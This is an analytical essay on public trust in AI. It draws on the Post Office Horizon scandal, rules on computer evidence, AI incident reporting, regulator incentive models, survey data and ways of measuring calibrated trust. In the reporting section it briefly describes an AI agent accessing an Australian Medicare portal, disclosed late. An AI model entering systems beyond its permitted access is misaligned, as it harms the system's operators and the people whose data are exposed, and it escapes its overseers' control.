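The British Post Office case shows the harm that can follow when the organisation with the records doesn't share them. From 1999, the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Faults in the software produced apparent shortfalls, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches personally liable. It prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Horizon was ordinary software rather than AI, but courts accepted its outputs much as people now accept those of AI systems.

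Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number of convictions at more than 700 between 2000 and 2015, while the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) cites reports of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. Prosecutions by bodies other than the Post Office may explain part of the difference. The Department for Work and Pensions alone prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

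Innocent sub-postmasters knew that their accounts didn't balance and that they had not taken the money. They could not inspect the software or other branches' accounts, and many later said the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else had the problem. Theft was a plausible explanation to a court that saw only one branch.

The total number of shortfalls could have cast doubt on theft as the explanation in a way that no single branch's losses could. Suppose that in a network of 10,000 branches, 0.5% normally have a theft in any year. That makes 50 thefts, with a standard deviation of about seven. If 100 branches report unexplained losses in the year after a new accounting system arrives, that is about seven standard deviations above the expected number, and a sudden rise in dishonesty is a poor explanation.

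The Post Office was in a position to do so, and it also had more direct evidence. According to Solicitors Journal, evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs a sub-postmaster would not have noticed and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. On Lackey's account of group justification, the Post Office's confidence in Horizon was unjustified because it would not have survived an honest look at all the evidence its members had or should have had.

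Sub-postmasters began to pool what they knew only after the trade magazine Computer Weekly published the experiences of seven of them in May 2009. That September, sub-postmasters formed an action group. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reports that the Post Office dismissed Second Sight, the independent firm investigating the complaints, in 2015, and spent more than £100 million trying to stop sub-postmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

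They proved it in a group lawsuit with 555 claimants, *Bates v Post Office*. Together they could pay for a computer expert and obtain Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which a lone defendant had little hope of doing. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that software errors could have caused the shortfalls (Bentham's Gaze, *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*). The Court of Appeal began quashing convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest. As of July 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions had not finished reviewing its own prosecutions.

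### Who must prove that the computer worked

A change in English law had made it easier to convict people on Horizon's evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing this section in 1997. The Post Office had supported repeal when the commission consulted on it. Since 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

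A defendant can rebut this presumption. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if she shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it worked. But the best evidence of a malfunction is usually in the records of the organisation that runs the software. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or the operator's own fault. Horizon's bugs were not visible to its operators, and the operators were not to blame for them.

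People disagree about how much the legal presumption that computers are reliable contributed to the sub-postmasters' convictions. Bentham's Gaze says that the Post Office relied on it. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that its author knows of no sub-postmaster's case in which anybody quoted the presumption, but notes the argument that it effectively reversed the burden of proof. Both may be right, since a court that assumes a computer was working doesn't need to cite the rule. In *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and points out that no change to the presumption can stop a party from misleading a court. Non-disclosure does seem to have been the greater wrong, but the presumption made it easier because the Post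 Office could win without producing any evidence about Horizon's reliability.

The presumption fits AI even less well. A language model that invents a legal precedent is working as designed, because its developer built it to produce plausible text. A court that learns the model was "operating correctly" still doesn't know how often such answers are wrong. Probable Futures, an academic project that responded to the ministry's consultation, argues that the error rates of such technology are evidence for the defence, and that developers and prosecutors should have to prove reliability.

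Reform has been slow. The ministry's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed to cover evidence generated by software, including AI and algorithms, but not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In September 2026, its page still showed no response. Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, arguing that AI made the presumption more dangerous, but withdrew the amendment in February 2026, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. In March she proposed a version that would have abolished the presumption and left the testing of computer evidence to rules of court. In the same debate, Lord Beamish spoke of following the matter up through the Criminal Procedure Rules, but complained that this "leaves in place the absurdity" of presuming that computers are reliable. The bill became law on 8 May, and the presumption appears to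 remain in force.

Successive governments have worried that proving every computer reliable would delay trials, since almost every case now involves computer evidence. Baroness Kidron argued that because computer evidence is so common, the law must not leave it unexamined. A duty to disclose the known errors in any software whose output is disputed would be much less burdensome than full proof of reliability, and it would have helped the sub-postmasters more than almost anything else.

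US federal judges have considered a rule for machine evidence. Rule 702 already requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods, but it may not apply if someone who knows nothing about an AI system presents its output. The proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The version published for comment in August 2025 covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of basic scientific instruments. Most commentators considered this too broad, so in May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) narrowed the proposed rule to AI.

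| | Section 69 (until 2000) | Present English presumption | US draft Rule 707 (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act first | The party that relies on the computer | The party that challenges it | The party that relies on the AI |
| What they must show | The computer worked, or its faults did not matter | The software may have malfunctioned | The output is more likely than not reliable, ordinarily through an expert |
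| Treatment of AI | No special rule | No special rule | Covers only AI outputs that would count as expert testimony from a person |
| Status | Repealed | Apparently in force | Not adopted |

The draft would also require advance notice to the other side. Under its explanatory note, judges should consider whether testers validated the system in similar conditions and whether evaluators independent of the developer had access to it. The court should usually exclude a result if nobody can explain how the system reached it, but may admit it if validation studies show a low error rate. This is close to Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism. The committee also suggests warning jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it.

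The narrower wording defines AI as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so it might not cover a program that only adds up a branch's accounts, as Horizon did.

The proposed rule may never take effect. Some commentators told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that courts were already seeing AI-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. The committee decided to consult technical experts before going further. At its October hearing, the experts struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from "ordinary uses of software", according to the law firm Baker Botts. By November, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (Overley, 2026) described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had earlier estimated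 that any version was more than three years away.

### Reporting, correction and fines

Courts usually see an error only after it has harmed someone. Regulators can act earlier if they learn of the error. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents, and possible ways to correct them, "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights.

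Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies that build products on somebody else's model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules.

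California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. It also gives the public a way to report one. But like the audit laws, it concerns catastrophic risks, so it would not cover a chatbot that gave 100 tenants the wrong deadline for an appeal. In Europe, that error would count as a serious incident only if somebody connected the wrong answers to a sufficiently serious harm.

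For most errors, the developer decides what happens. It can correct a model or withdraw an update within days, much faster than any regulator. But a correction improves only future answers. The 100 tenants would still believe the old deadline unless the company told them about the error, as carmakers do when they write to owners of cars with faulty brakes.

A developer may also be the only party that knows something went wrong. OpenAI was late in disclosing that one of its AI agents had accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the pooling example, 100 people outside the company had seen an odd answer. But when an agent enters someone else's computer system, outsiders may notice nothing, because the intrusion can look like ordinary traffic. Until the developer discloses it, the system's operator may not know to check its records, close the security gap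 or warn the people whose data are at risk. A duty to report to European or Californian officials doesn't guarantee that an Australian agency will hear in time, so developers also need a duty to tell those affected.

Late disclosure also makes a developer's public record look better than it should. If a developer discovers two incidents a month and takes three months to disclose each one, outsiders are always unaware of about six. A legal deadline reduces this number only if somebody can check when the developer first knew about each incident, which requires records that the developer can't quietly alter.

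### What penalties show

Knowles and Richards argued that people come to trust AI when they see authorities enforce the rules. Penalties are good evidence about a regulator only if the regulator punishes the right people, and the absence of penalties is hard to interpret.

Suppose an AI product is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is unsafe, a vigilant regulator would catch and fine its maker within a year 90% of the time, and an inattentive one only 5% of the time. Neither would fine the maker of a safe product. After a year without a fine, people can be 91% confident that the product is safe if they know the regulator is vigilant, but only 51% confident if they know it is inattentive.

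The public often doesn't know whether its regulator is vigilant. If the odds are even, a year without a fine should raise confidence in the product to 66% but lower the probability that the regulator is vigilant from 50% to 36%. A fine would show that the product is unsafe and raise that probability to 95%. A fine should therefore make people trust the company less and the regulator more. People who hear only that AI companies keep getting fined might wrongly conclude that regulation is failing.

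In the Horizon case, the authorities punished the wrong people. Each of the hundreds of convictions could look like further confirmation that Horizon's figures were right. The people whose decisions led to the convictions faced no comparable penalties for decades. According to headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*, police were still focusing on 15 suspects at the end of November 2026.

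A regulator can estimate what share of faults it detects by planting known ones, with the developer's agreement and where they can do no harm, and counting how many get reported. It can also compare two independent searches. If users report 40 faults, an audit reveals 30, and 12 appear on both lists, then users found 12 of the auditors' 30, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all faults, the total is 40/0.4, or 100. The two lists contain 58 different faults, so about 42 remain undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because some faults are easy for everybody to find, which increases the overlap and makes the searches look more thorough than they are.

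### Users who watch the regulator

Regulators also need a reason to look for errors, since inspections cost money and may embarrass powerful companies. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which people gradually copy the most successful strategies. Users decide whether to trust AI, developers whether to build it safely, and regulators whether to enforce the rules. In the model, safe AI and user trust emerge only if regulators benefit from doing their job well. Governments can reward good regulators, which works to some extent if the AI isn't too risky for users. Users can also base their trust on how effective the regulator is, which works if enforcement isn't too expensive.

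A simpler game shows why the second method can work. Suppose a regulator receives 5 units of funding if people use the products it oversees, and nothing if they don't. Suppose also that proper enforcement costs it 2 units.

| Users' policy | Diligent regulator gets | Lazy regulator gets |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the products whatever the regulator does | 3 | 5 |
| Trust them only if the regulator is diligent | 3 | 0 |

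A regulator does better by being lazy if people trust it unconditionally, and by being diligent if they watch its record and read that record correctly. If they recognise either kind of regulator with probability q, a diligent regulator's expected payoff is 5q − 2 and a lazy one's is 5(1 − q), so diligence is the better choice only if q is above 0.7. If a regulator can look busy without finding anything, people will mistake it for a diligent one too often for the threat of losing their trust to work.

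Few people have time to study a regulator's record, and each can hope that others will. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, therefore include commentators in their model, who investigate developers or regulators and advise users. They find that good reporting can partly substitute for formal regulation, provided that commentators have enough incentive to take on costly investigations. Computer Weekly did this for the sub-postmasters, but ten years passed between its first report and the court's ruling. These models show which incentives could work, but they can't measure how closely real users follow a regulator's record.

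Users who do react to bad news may react too much or too little. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, model how trust and controversy affect each other. Each person's trust depends on her original attitude, the trust of the people around her and the controversies she hears about. Controversies fade from memory but also provoke new ones. If we leave out the influence of trust on controversy, the amount of controversy changes by a factor of γ + β each period, where γ is the share that people remember and β is the amount of new controversy that each unit provokes. With γ = 0.6, the controversy dies away if β is 0.3, because the factor is 0.9, but keeps growing if β is 0.5, because the factor is 1.1.

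The level of trust doesn't appear in this condition, so a society's high trust in AI may collapse after a single scandal, while low trust may be stable. Lai and colleagues have not fitted the model to data, and one version of it assumes that more trust leads to more controversy. They also stress that stability does not show that a system is fair. It doesn't show that the system is reliable either, because the model includes only what people perceive. Official trust in Horizon stayed very stable through most of two decades of complaints because the people who complained could not get at the evidence.

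## Measuring whether a society's trust matches what a system deserves

Comparing trust in an AI system with its reliability requires measuring how far people trust its outputs and how often those outputs are right. Outsiders could not make this comparison for Horizon. Haritz, Krone and Liebig (2026), in *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education*, set out the usual terms for the result. Overtrust is confidence that a system does not merit. Undertrust is the rejection of a system that is safe and reliable. Trust is calibrated when people's confidence follows what the system can and can't do.

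Researchers have mostly measured trust by asking people about it. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI, nearly 60% of which used surveys. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times in the average paper, although only about a tenth focused on trust. Some researchers used the word to mean a system's technical robustness, and others used it to mean confidence in the system's developer or in the institution deploying it.

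### What the large surveys ask

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest surveys of trust in AI, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. The University of Melbourne team worked independently, with funding from the consulting firm KPMG. They surveyed at least 1,000 people online in each country between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. Each respondent answered questions about one randomly chosen kind of AI, including how willing they were to trust it.

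| Kind of AI | Unwilling | Neither | Willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 36% | 19% | 45% |
| Generative AI, such as chatbots | 37% | 19% | 44% |
| AI for hiring and promotion | 39% | 19% | 42% |
| AI in healthcare | 30% | 18% | 52% |
| All respondents | 35% | 19% | 46% |

The overall figure of 46% does not measure how many people think AI gives right answers. The team counts both relying on a system's output and sharing data with it as trust, so a woman who believes a chatbot's answers but won't give it her medical records might well say she is unwilling to trust it. When the researchers asked about AI's qualities separately, 65% of people had faith in its technical ability, which includes accurate output, and 52% in its safety and ethics.

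The wording may also have affected the results. Respondents in the healthcare group read before the questions that such AI is "used to improve the diagnosis of disease", which suggests that it works. Gillespie and colleagues attribute the higher trust in healthcare AI to its direct benefits and to people's confidence in doctors, but the description could account for part of it. The samples matched each country's population by age, gender and region, but not by education. Half of respondents had been to university, and graduates reported more trust in AI than others. The survey may therefore overstate trust in countries where few adults have degrees.

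Respondents also had either no particular product in mind or different ones. In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults which technology they first think of when they hear about AI. About three in ten mentioned chatbots and about one in ten mentioned robots and science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of psychological research, recommends asking "Trust which AI to do what?" instead of "Do people trust AI?"

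Even if the survey had asked about one product, its result would be a share of people, like the 46%, while a system's accuracy is a share of answers. If a system is right 80% of the time, it doesn't follow that 80% of people should trust it. Researchers could instead ask, "Out of 100 answers of this kind from this system, how many do you think are right?" The replies could be compared directly with the system's accuracy on those answers.

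### Distrusting AI and using it anyway

In the 47-country survey, 66% of people said they intentionally used AI at least every few months, but 54% were not willing to trust it. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents regularly used AI without being willing to trust it.

Use has also grown while trust has fallen. In the 17 countries that Gillespie and colleagues surveyed in both 2022 and 2024, the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. The Reuters Institute's *Gen AI and News Report 2025* (2025) found that, across six countries, the share of people who had ever used a chatbot or similar system rose from 40% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, and the share who used one weekly rose from 18% to 34%.

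In the United States, 49% of adults now use chatbots, while 40% expect AI to harm society and 59% lack confidence that companies will develop it responsibly, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026). Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 stand out for their use of AI but are also more likely than older people to expect it to harm them and society. These findings need not conflict, since someone can think a chatbot's answers are accurate and still fear that it will take her job. About three in ten Americans said chatbots help keep them informed, and only 5% said chatbots make them less informed.

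News is a better test, because people who ask a chatbot about the news presumably want true answers. The Reuters Institute's Digital News Report 2026 draws on an online survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*. Press Gazette reports that a fifth of people said they trust answers from AI chatbots, while 37% trust the news in general. Weekly use of chatbots for news still rose from 7% to 10% in a year. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, while 4% regularly click through to the original sources. If both figures are for the same users, at least 52% of them neither say they trust the answers nor regularly open the sources.

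Two-thirds of the employees who used AI at work told Gillespie and colleagues that they had relied on its output without evaluating it, though some had done so only rarely. 42% had done so at least sometimes. More than half said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. The true figures may be higher, since people don't like to admit carelessness even in an anonymous survey. Employees with some training in AI were more likely to engage critically with it most of the time (53%, compared with 40% of those without training). But they were also more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use (63% compared with 46%), which includes hiding their use of AI and breaking company rules. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often people used AI.

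Everett and colleagues explain such results by separating three things that surveys often mix: whether people think a system deserves trust, whether they are willing to rely on it, and whether they do rely on it. They cite a study, not yet peer-reviewed, in which people in several countries said they trusted moral advice from AI less than advice from humans, but changed their judgments by similar amounts after receiving either. Other people say they trust a system but never use it. In the 47-country survey, the correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust accounted for about 23% of the variation in how much people used AI.

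### Whether people follow the right answers

Because attitudes predict behaviour only loosely, researchers also need to observe what people do with particular outputs. Users rely on a system appropriately when they follow its right outputs and reject its wrong ones. For example, an AI system might answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 800 right. Its users follow 720 of the right answers and 160 of the 200 wrong ones. The table compares these users with people who follow the same number of answers but choose them at random, and with people who are better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

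| | Random followers | Users in the example | More discerning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 800 | 704 | 720 | 760 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 200 | 176 | 160 | 120 |
| Share of all answers followed | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Share of followed answers that were right | 80% | 82% | 86% |
| Share of final decisions that were right | 73% | 76% | 84% |

All three groups follow the AI 88% of the time, so this figure alone doesn't show how well they judge its answers. When the users in the example follow the AI, it is right 82% of the time, barely more often than it is overall. They decide correctly in only 760 cases, by following 720 right answers and rejecting 40 wrong ones. They would have done better by following the AI every time, with 800 right decisions, because they rejected twice as many right answers as wrong ones.

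Their caution may still be worthwhile. Compared with people who follow every answer, these users avoid following 40 wrong answers but reject 80 right ones. Their caution therefore reduces total harm if following a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it might when a rejection only leads to a second test.

Agreement with the AI can also look like reliance when it isn't. A user who already had the same answer did not need the AI's. To find out what the advice changed, researchers can ask people for their own answers first. The users in the example might have started with the same answer as the AI in 620 cases, of which 520 were right and 100 wrong. They disagreed with it in the other 380:

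| First disagreement | Cases | Users who switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right | 280 | 200 (71%) |
| The AI was wrong | 100 | 60 (60%) |

On their own, these users would have been right in 520 + 100 = 620 cases. The AI therefore raised their accuracy from 62% to 76%, even though they were only slightly more willing to accept its good advice than its bad advice. If they had always chosen correctly between their answer and the AI's, they would have reached 90%, because both were wrong in the other 10% of cases.

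Asking participants for their own answers first may make them more reluctant to accept the AI's, whereas in everyday use people often ask a chatbot before they have formed any view. Researchers can check for this effect by asking only half the participants to answer first and comparing how often each half ends up with the AI's answer.

### An average that matches by accident

A society's average trust in a system can match the system's reliability even if no individual's trust does. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time. Half the public believes it is always right, and the other half thinks it is right 40% of the time. Average trust is 70%, but everyone's estimate is off by 30 points. The first half will accept mistakes they should have checked for, and the second half will ignore advice that could have helped them.

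A better measure averages the squared difference between each person's trust, t, and the system's reliability, r. It splits into two parts:

average of (t − r)² = (average t − r)² + variance of t

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is 30², or 900. In another society, everyone might believe the system is right 65% of the time. Their average is wrong by five points, so the first part is 25, but they all agree, so the second is zero. Their trust is much better calibrated, although the first society would look better if we compared only the averages.

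The same problem arises within one person's trust. If the system is right 90% of the time about adults' illnesses and 50% of the time about children's, a parent who expects it to be right 70% of the time on both will accept too much of its advice about her daughter and too little about herself.

### Why people trust what they trust

Two people can give the same survey answer even if only one has a good reason for it. In *Conditional Values*, Flanders and Nungsari (2026) analysed provisional data from the latest World Values Survey, in which 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories said whether AI was good or bad for humanity. General optimism about science and technology was the best predictor of a favourable answer overall and among the leading predictors in every national sample. The paper has not been peer-reviewed.

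Optimism of this kind has some value as evidence. Someone whose phone, car and medicines have nearly always worked has some reason to expect the next technology to work too. But, like the patient with the expensive-looking screen, she would expect this whether the system was good or bad. Her survey answer doesn't show whether she is relying on this optimism or on the results of a careful trial.

In *Through the Sands of Time*, Ferrario argues that a person's degree of confidence in an AI system is justified only if the way she formed it tends to produce confidence that matches what systems deserve. One match is not enough, because she could have been lucky. Researchers could test this by showing people several systems whose reliability is known. If one system is right 95% of the time and another 65%, a person who judges only by how fluently the systems write might estimate that both are right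 80% of the time. Each estimate would be off by 15 percentage points, even though her average would be correct.

Surveys could also ask people why they trust a system, though their answers would need checking. Everett and colleagues report that people form impressions of competence and character from minimal cues, often automatically, so a respondent may give a respectable reason that had little influence on her trust. If many people say they trust a medical system because the health ministry tested it, researchers could ask a random half to imagine that the ministry had withdrawn its approval. Those who say their trust would not fall probably had some other reason.

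The replies would also show how many separate reasons lie behind a figure such as "90% trust the system". If nearly all of those people cite one ministry test, their trust is justified only to the extent that the test is reliable.

### Trust and reliability at different dates

Ferrario treats trustworthiness as something that changes over time, and a survey that takes months to publish can miss such a change. If people trusted a system at 70% when it was right 70% of the time, and an update has since raised its accuracy to 85%, they now undertrust it by 15 points, though their trust hasn't changed. If the update instead lowered its accuracy, they would now overtrust it, and the survey would not show this.

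Trust in AI declined between 2022 and 2024, but we can't tell from the surveys whether it moved closer to what the systems deserved or further away, because nobody measured the reliability of the systems respondents were thinking of at either date. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that people have learned more about AI's limitations and now rely on it more thoughtfully, which may be right. However, the 2022 survey took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so people probably had different systems in mind two years later. Worry about AI also rose from 49% to 62%, which could have lowered trust regardless of the systems' accuracy.

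### Who decides which answers were right

Measuring calibration requires ground truth, which is scarcest for some of the outputs that matter most, such as ten-year forecasts and advice about whether to leave a job. Researchers will naturally study questions with known answers, but users can also discover their own mistakes on those questions, so their trust is probably better calibrated there than elsewhere. A society could do well in every such study and still trust AI far too much on questions that nobody can check.

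Where ground truth exists, somebody has to supply it, and that person can be wrong. If an AI is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, and the specialist who marks its answers is right on 90%, with independent mistakes, they will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

The AI would therefore appear to be right only 74% of the time. If the specialist instead made all her mistakes on questions the AI also got wrong, she and the AI would agree 90% of the time, and the AI would look much better than it is. So a marker who shares the AI's misconceptions can make people's overtrust look like good judgement.

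The public also needs some reason to trust the marker. Alvin Goldman wrote about how hard it is for a novice to choose between experts who disagree. She lacks the expertise to judge their claims directly, and if she asks a third expert to decide, she needs a reason to trust that one too.

One solution is to look at experts' records on claims that novices can eventually check. Someone who can't follow the astronomy can still see whether an eclipse arrives on the predicted day. A laboratory that grades AI outputs could include questions whose answers will soon become public, such as the result of an operation or a court's ruling, and publish how often its grades on them were right. A good score would give people a reason to believe its other grades, though a weaker one the more the other questions differ from those with public answers.

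### When AI helps to produce the evidence

Specialists are expensive, so researchers increasingly use AI to grade work instead. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to produce the ratings. This figure measures how much work the company hands to AI, not how often AI outputs are right, but people may still take it as evidence of what AI can be trusted to do.

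AI graders tend to favour models that resemble them, so the 26% could be too high. Most of the increase would be real if the raters were equally generous in both months, but some of it would not be if Anthropic used a more generous model for the later ratings. Outsiders could check by having people rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the AI's ratings.

The same method would make AI marking useful for measuring reliability. An AI marker might pass 85% of 10,000 answers. Specialists then mark 400 of those answers, chosen at random, and find that the AI passed 32 wrong answers and failed 8 right ones. The AI therefore overstated accuracy by 24 answers in 400, or six percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 79%. The margin of error is about three percentage points, compared with four from the specialists' marks alone. The AI's marks add a little precision, but nearly all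 the reason to believe the result comes from the specialists' marks.

### What happens when the results come out

Publishing a system's reliability can improve calibration, but it can also make an earlier survey of people's trust out of date. If people learn that a system is right 70% of the time, those who thought it infallible may trust it less, and those who thought it was right 40% of the time may trust it more.

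Scores can also change what developers do. If a regulator publicly ranked companies by how much people trust their AI, companies would have a reason to make their systems seem more trustworthy, which may be cheaper than making them more accurate. Everett and colleagues warn that research on which features increase trust can help developers design systems that gain trust they don't deserve. Developers could misuse certificates for trustworthy AI in the same way.

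A target for calibration is harder to exploit, but developers can still game a poorly designed one. Suppose a system is right 70% of the time and people trust it at 85%. If the regulator rewards companies for closing this gap, the developer could attach the same warning to every answer, lowering average trust to 70% without helping users notice which answers are wrong. The regulator would do better to publish how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, because a uniform warning would tend to lower both.

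### Persuasion

A persuasive system can gain people's trust without becoming any more reliable. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. A system that can change people's opinions or get them to donate may well be able to get them to accept a diagnosis, though that is a different task.

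Everett and colleagues point out that when people revise their judgments after receiving AI advice, some researchers call it trust and others call it persuasion. Whether the revision helps depends on whether the person or the AI was right when they disagreed. If the AI in the earlier example argued so well that users switched to its answer in 90% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, they would be right 78% of the time instead of 76%, because the AI was right in 280 of the 380 disagreements. On a subject where it was right in only 100 of the 380 disagreements, users would be right 80% of the time on their own but 64% of the time after the same persuasion. In both cases they would end up with the AI's answer about 96% of the time, so a study that measured only how often people followed its advice could not distinguish the helpful result from the harmful one.

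### What a defensible measurement would contain

Researchers can't solve all these problems, but they can avoid claiming more than they have measured. The table shows what they would need to report about an AI system that advises people on new symptoms.

| Part of the measurement | What to report |
|---|---|
| Domain | Advice to adults on whether to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance |
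| Version | The exact model and instructions in use, with the dates of the study |
| Group | Separate results for, say, older people, recent immigrants and people without a regular doctor, before any average |
| Behaviour | What users would have done alone, what they did after the advice, and how often they followed it when it was right and when it was wrong |
| Independent ground truth | Judgements by doctors who did not see the AI's advice and have no stake in the result, with an estimate of their own error rate |
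| Grounds | Why people say they trust the system, and whether their trust falls when they lose that reason |

This would take far more work than a survey, so a society could do it only for the uses where misplaced trust does the most harm. Annual surveys would still help to notice sudden changes in attitudes and decide where to look more closely.

Good systems are also harder to study than bad ones, because they make fewer mistakes for users to catch. If a system is right 95% of the time, 1,000 pieces of advice will include only about 50 errors. If users follow 40 of those, the estimate that they follow wrong advice 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 11 points. Researchers could add more errors on purpose, using written cases so that nobody comes to harm, but participants would become more suspicious than ordinary users, because people quickly lose trust in a system they see making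 mistakes. Researchers could instead show each of 1,000 people 20 pieces of advice, one of them wrong, which keeps the error rate at 5% and reduces the margin to about 2.5 points. For a system that makes one mistake in 1,000 answers, the same precision would require a million pieces of advice.
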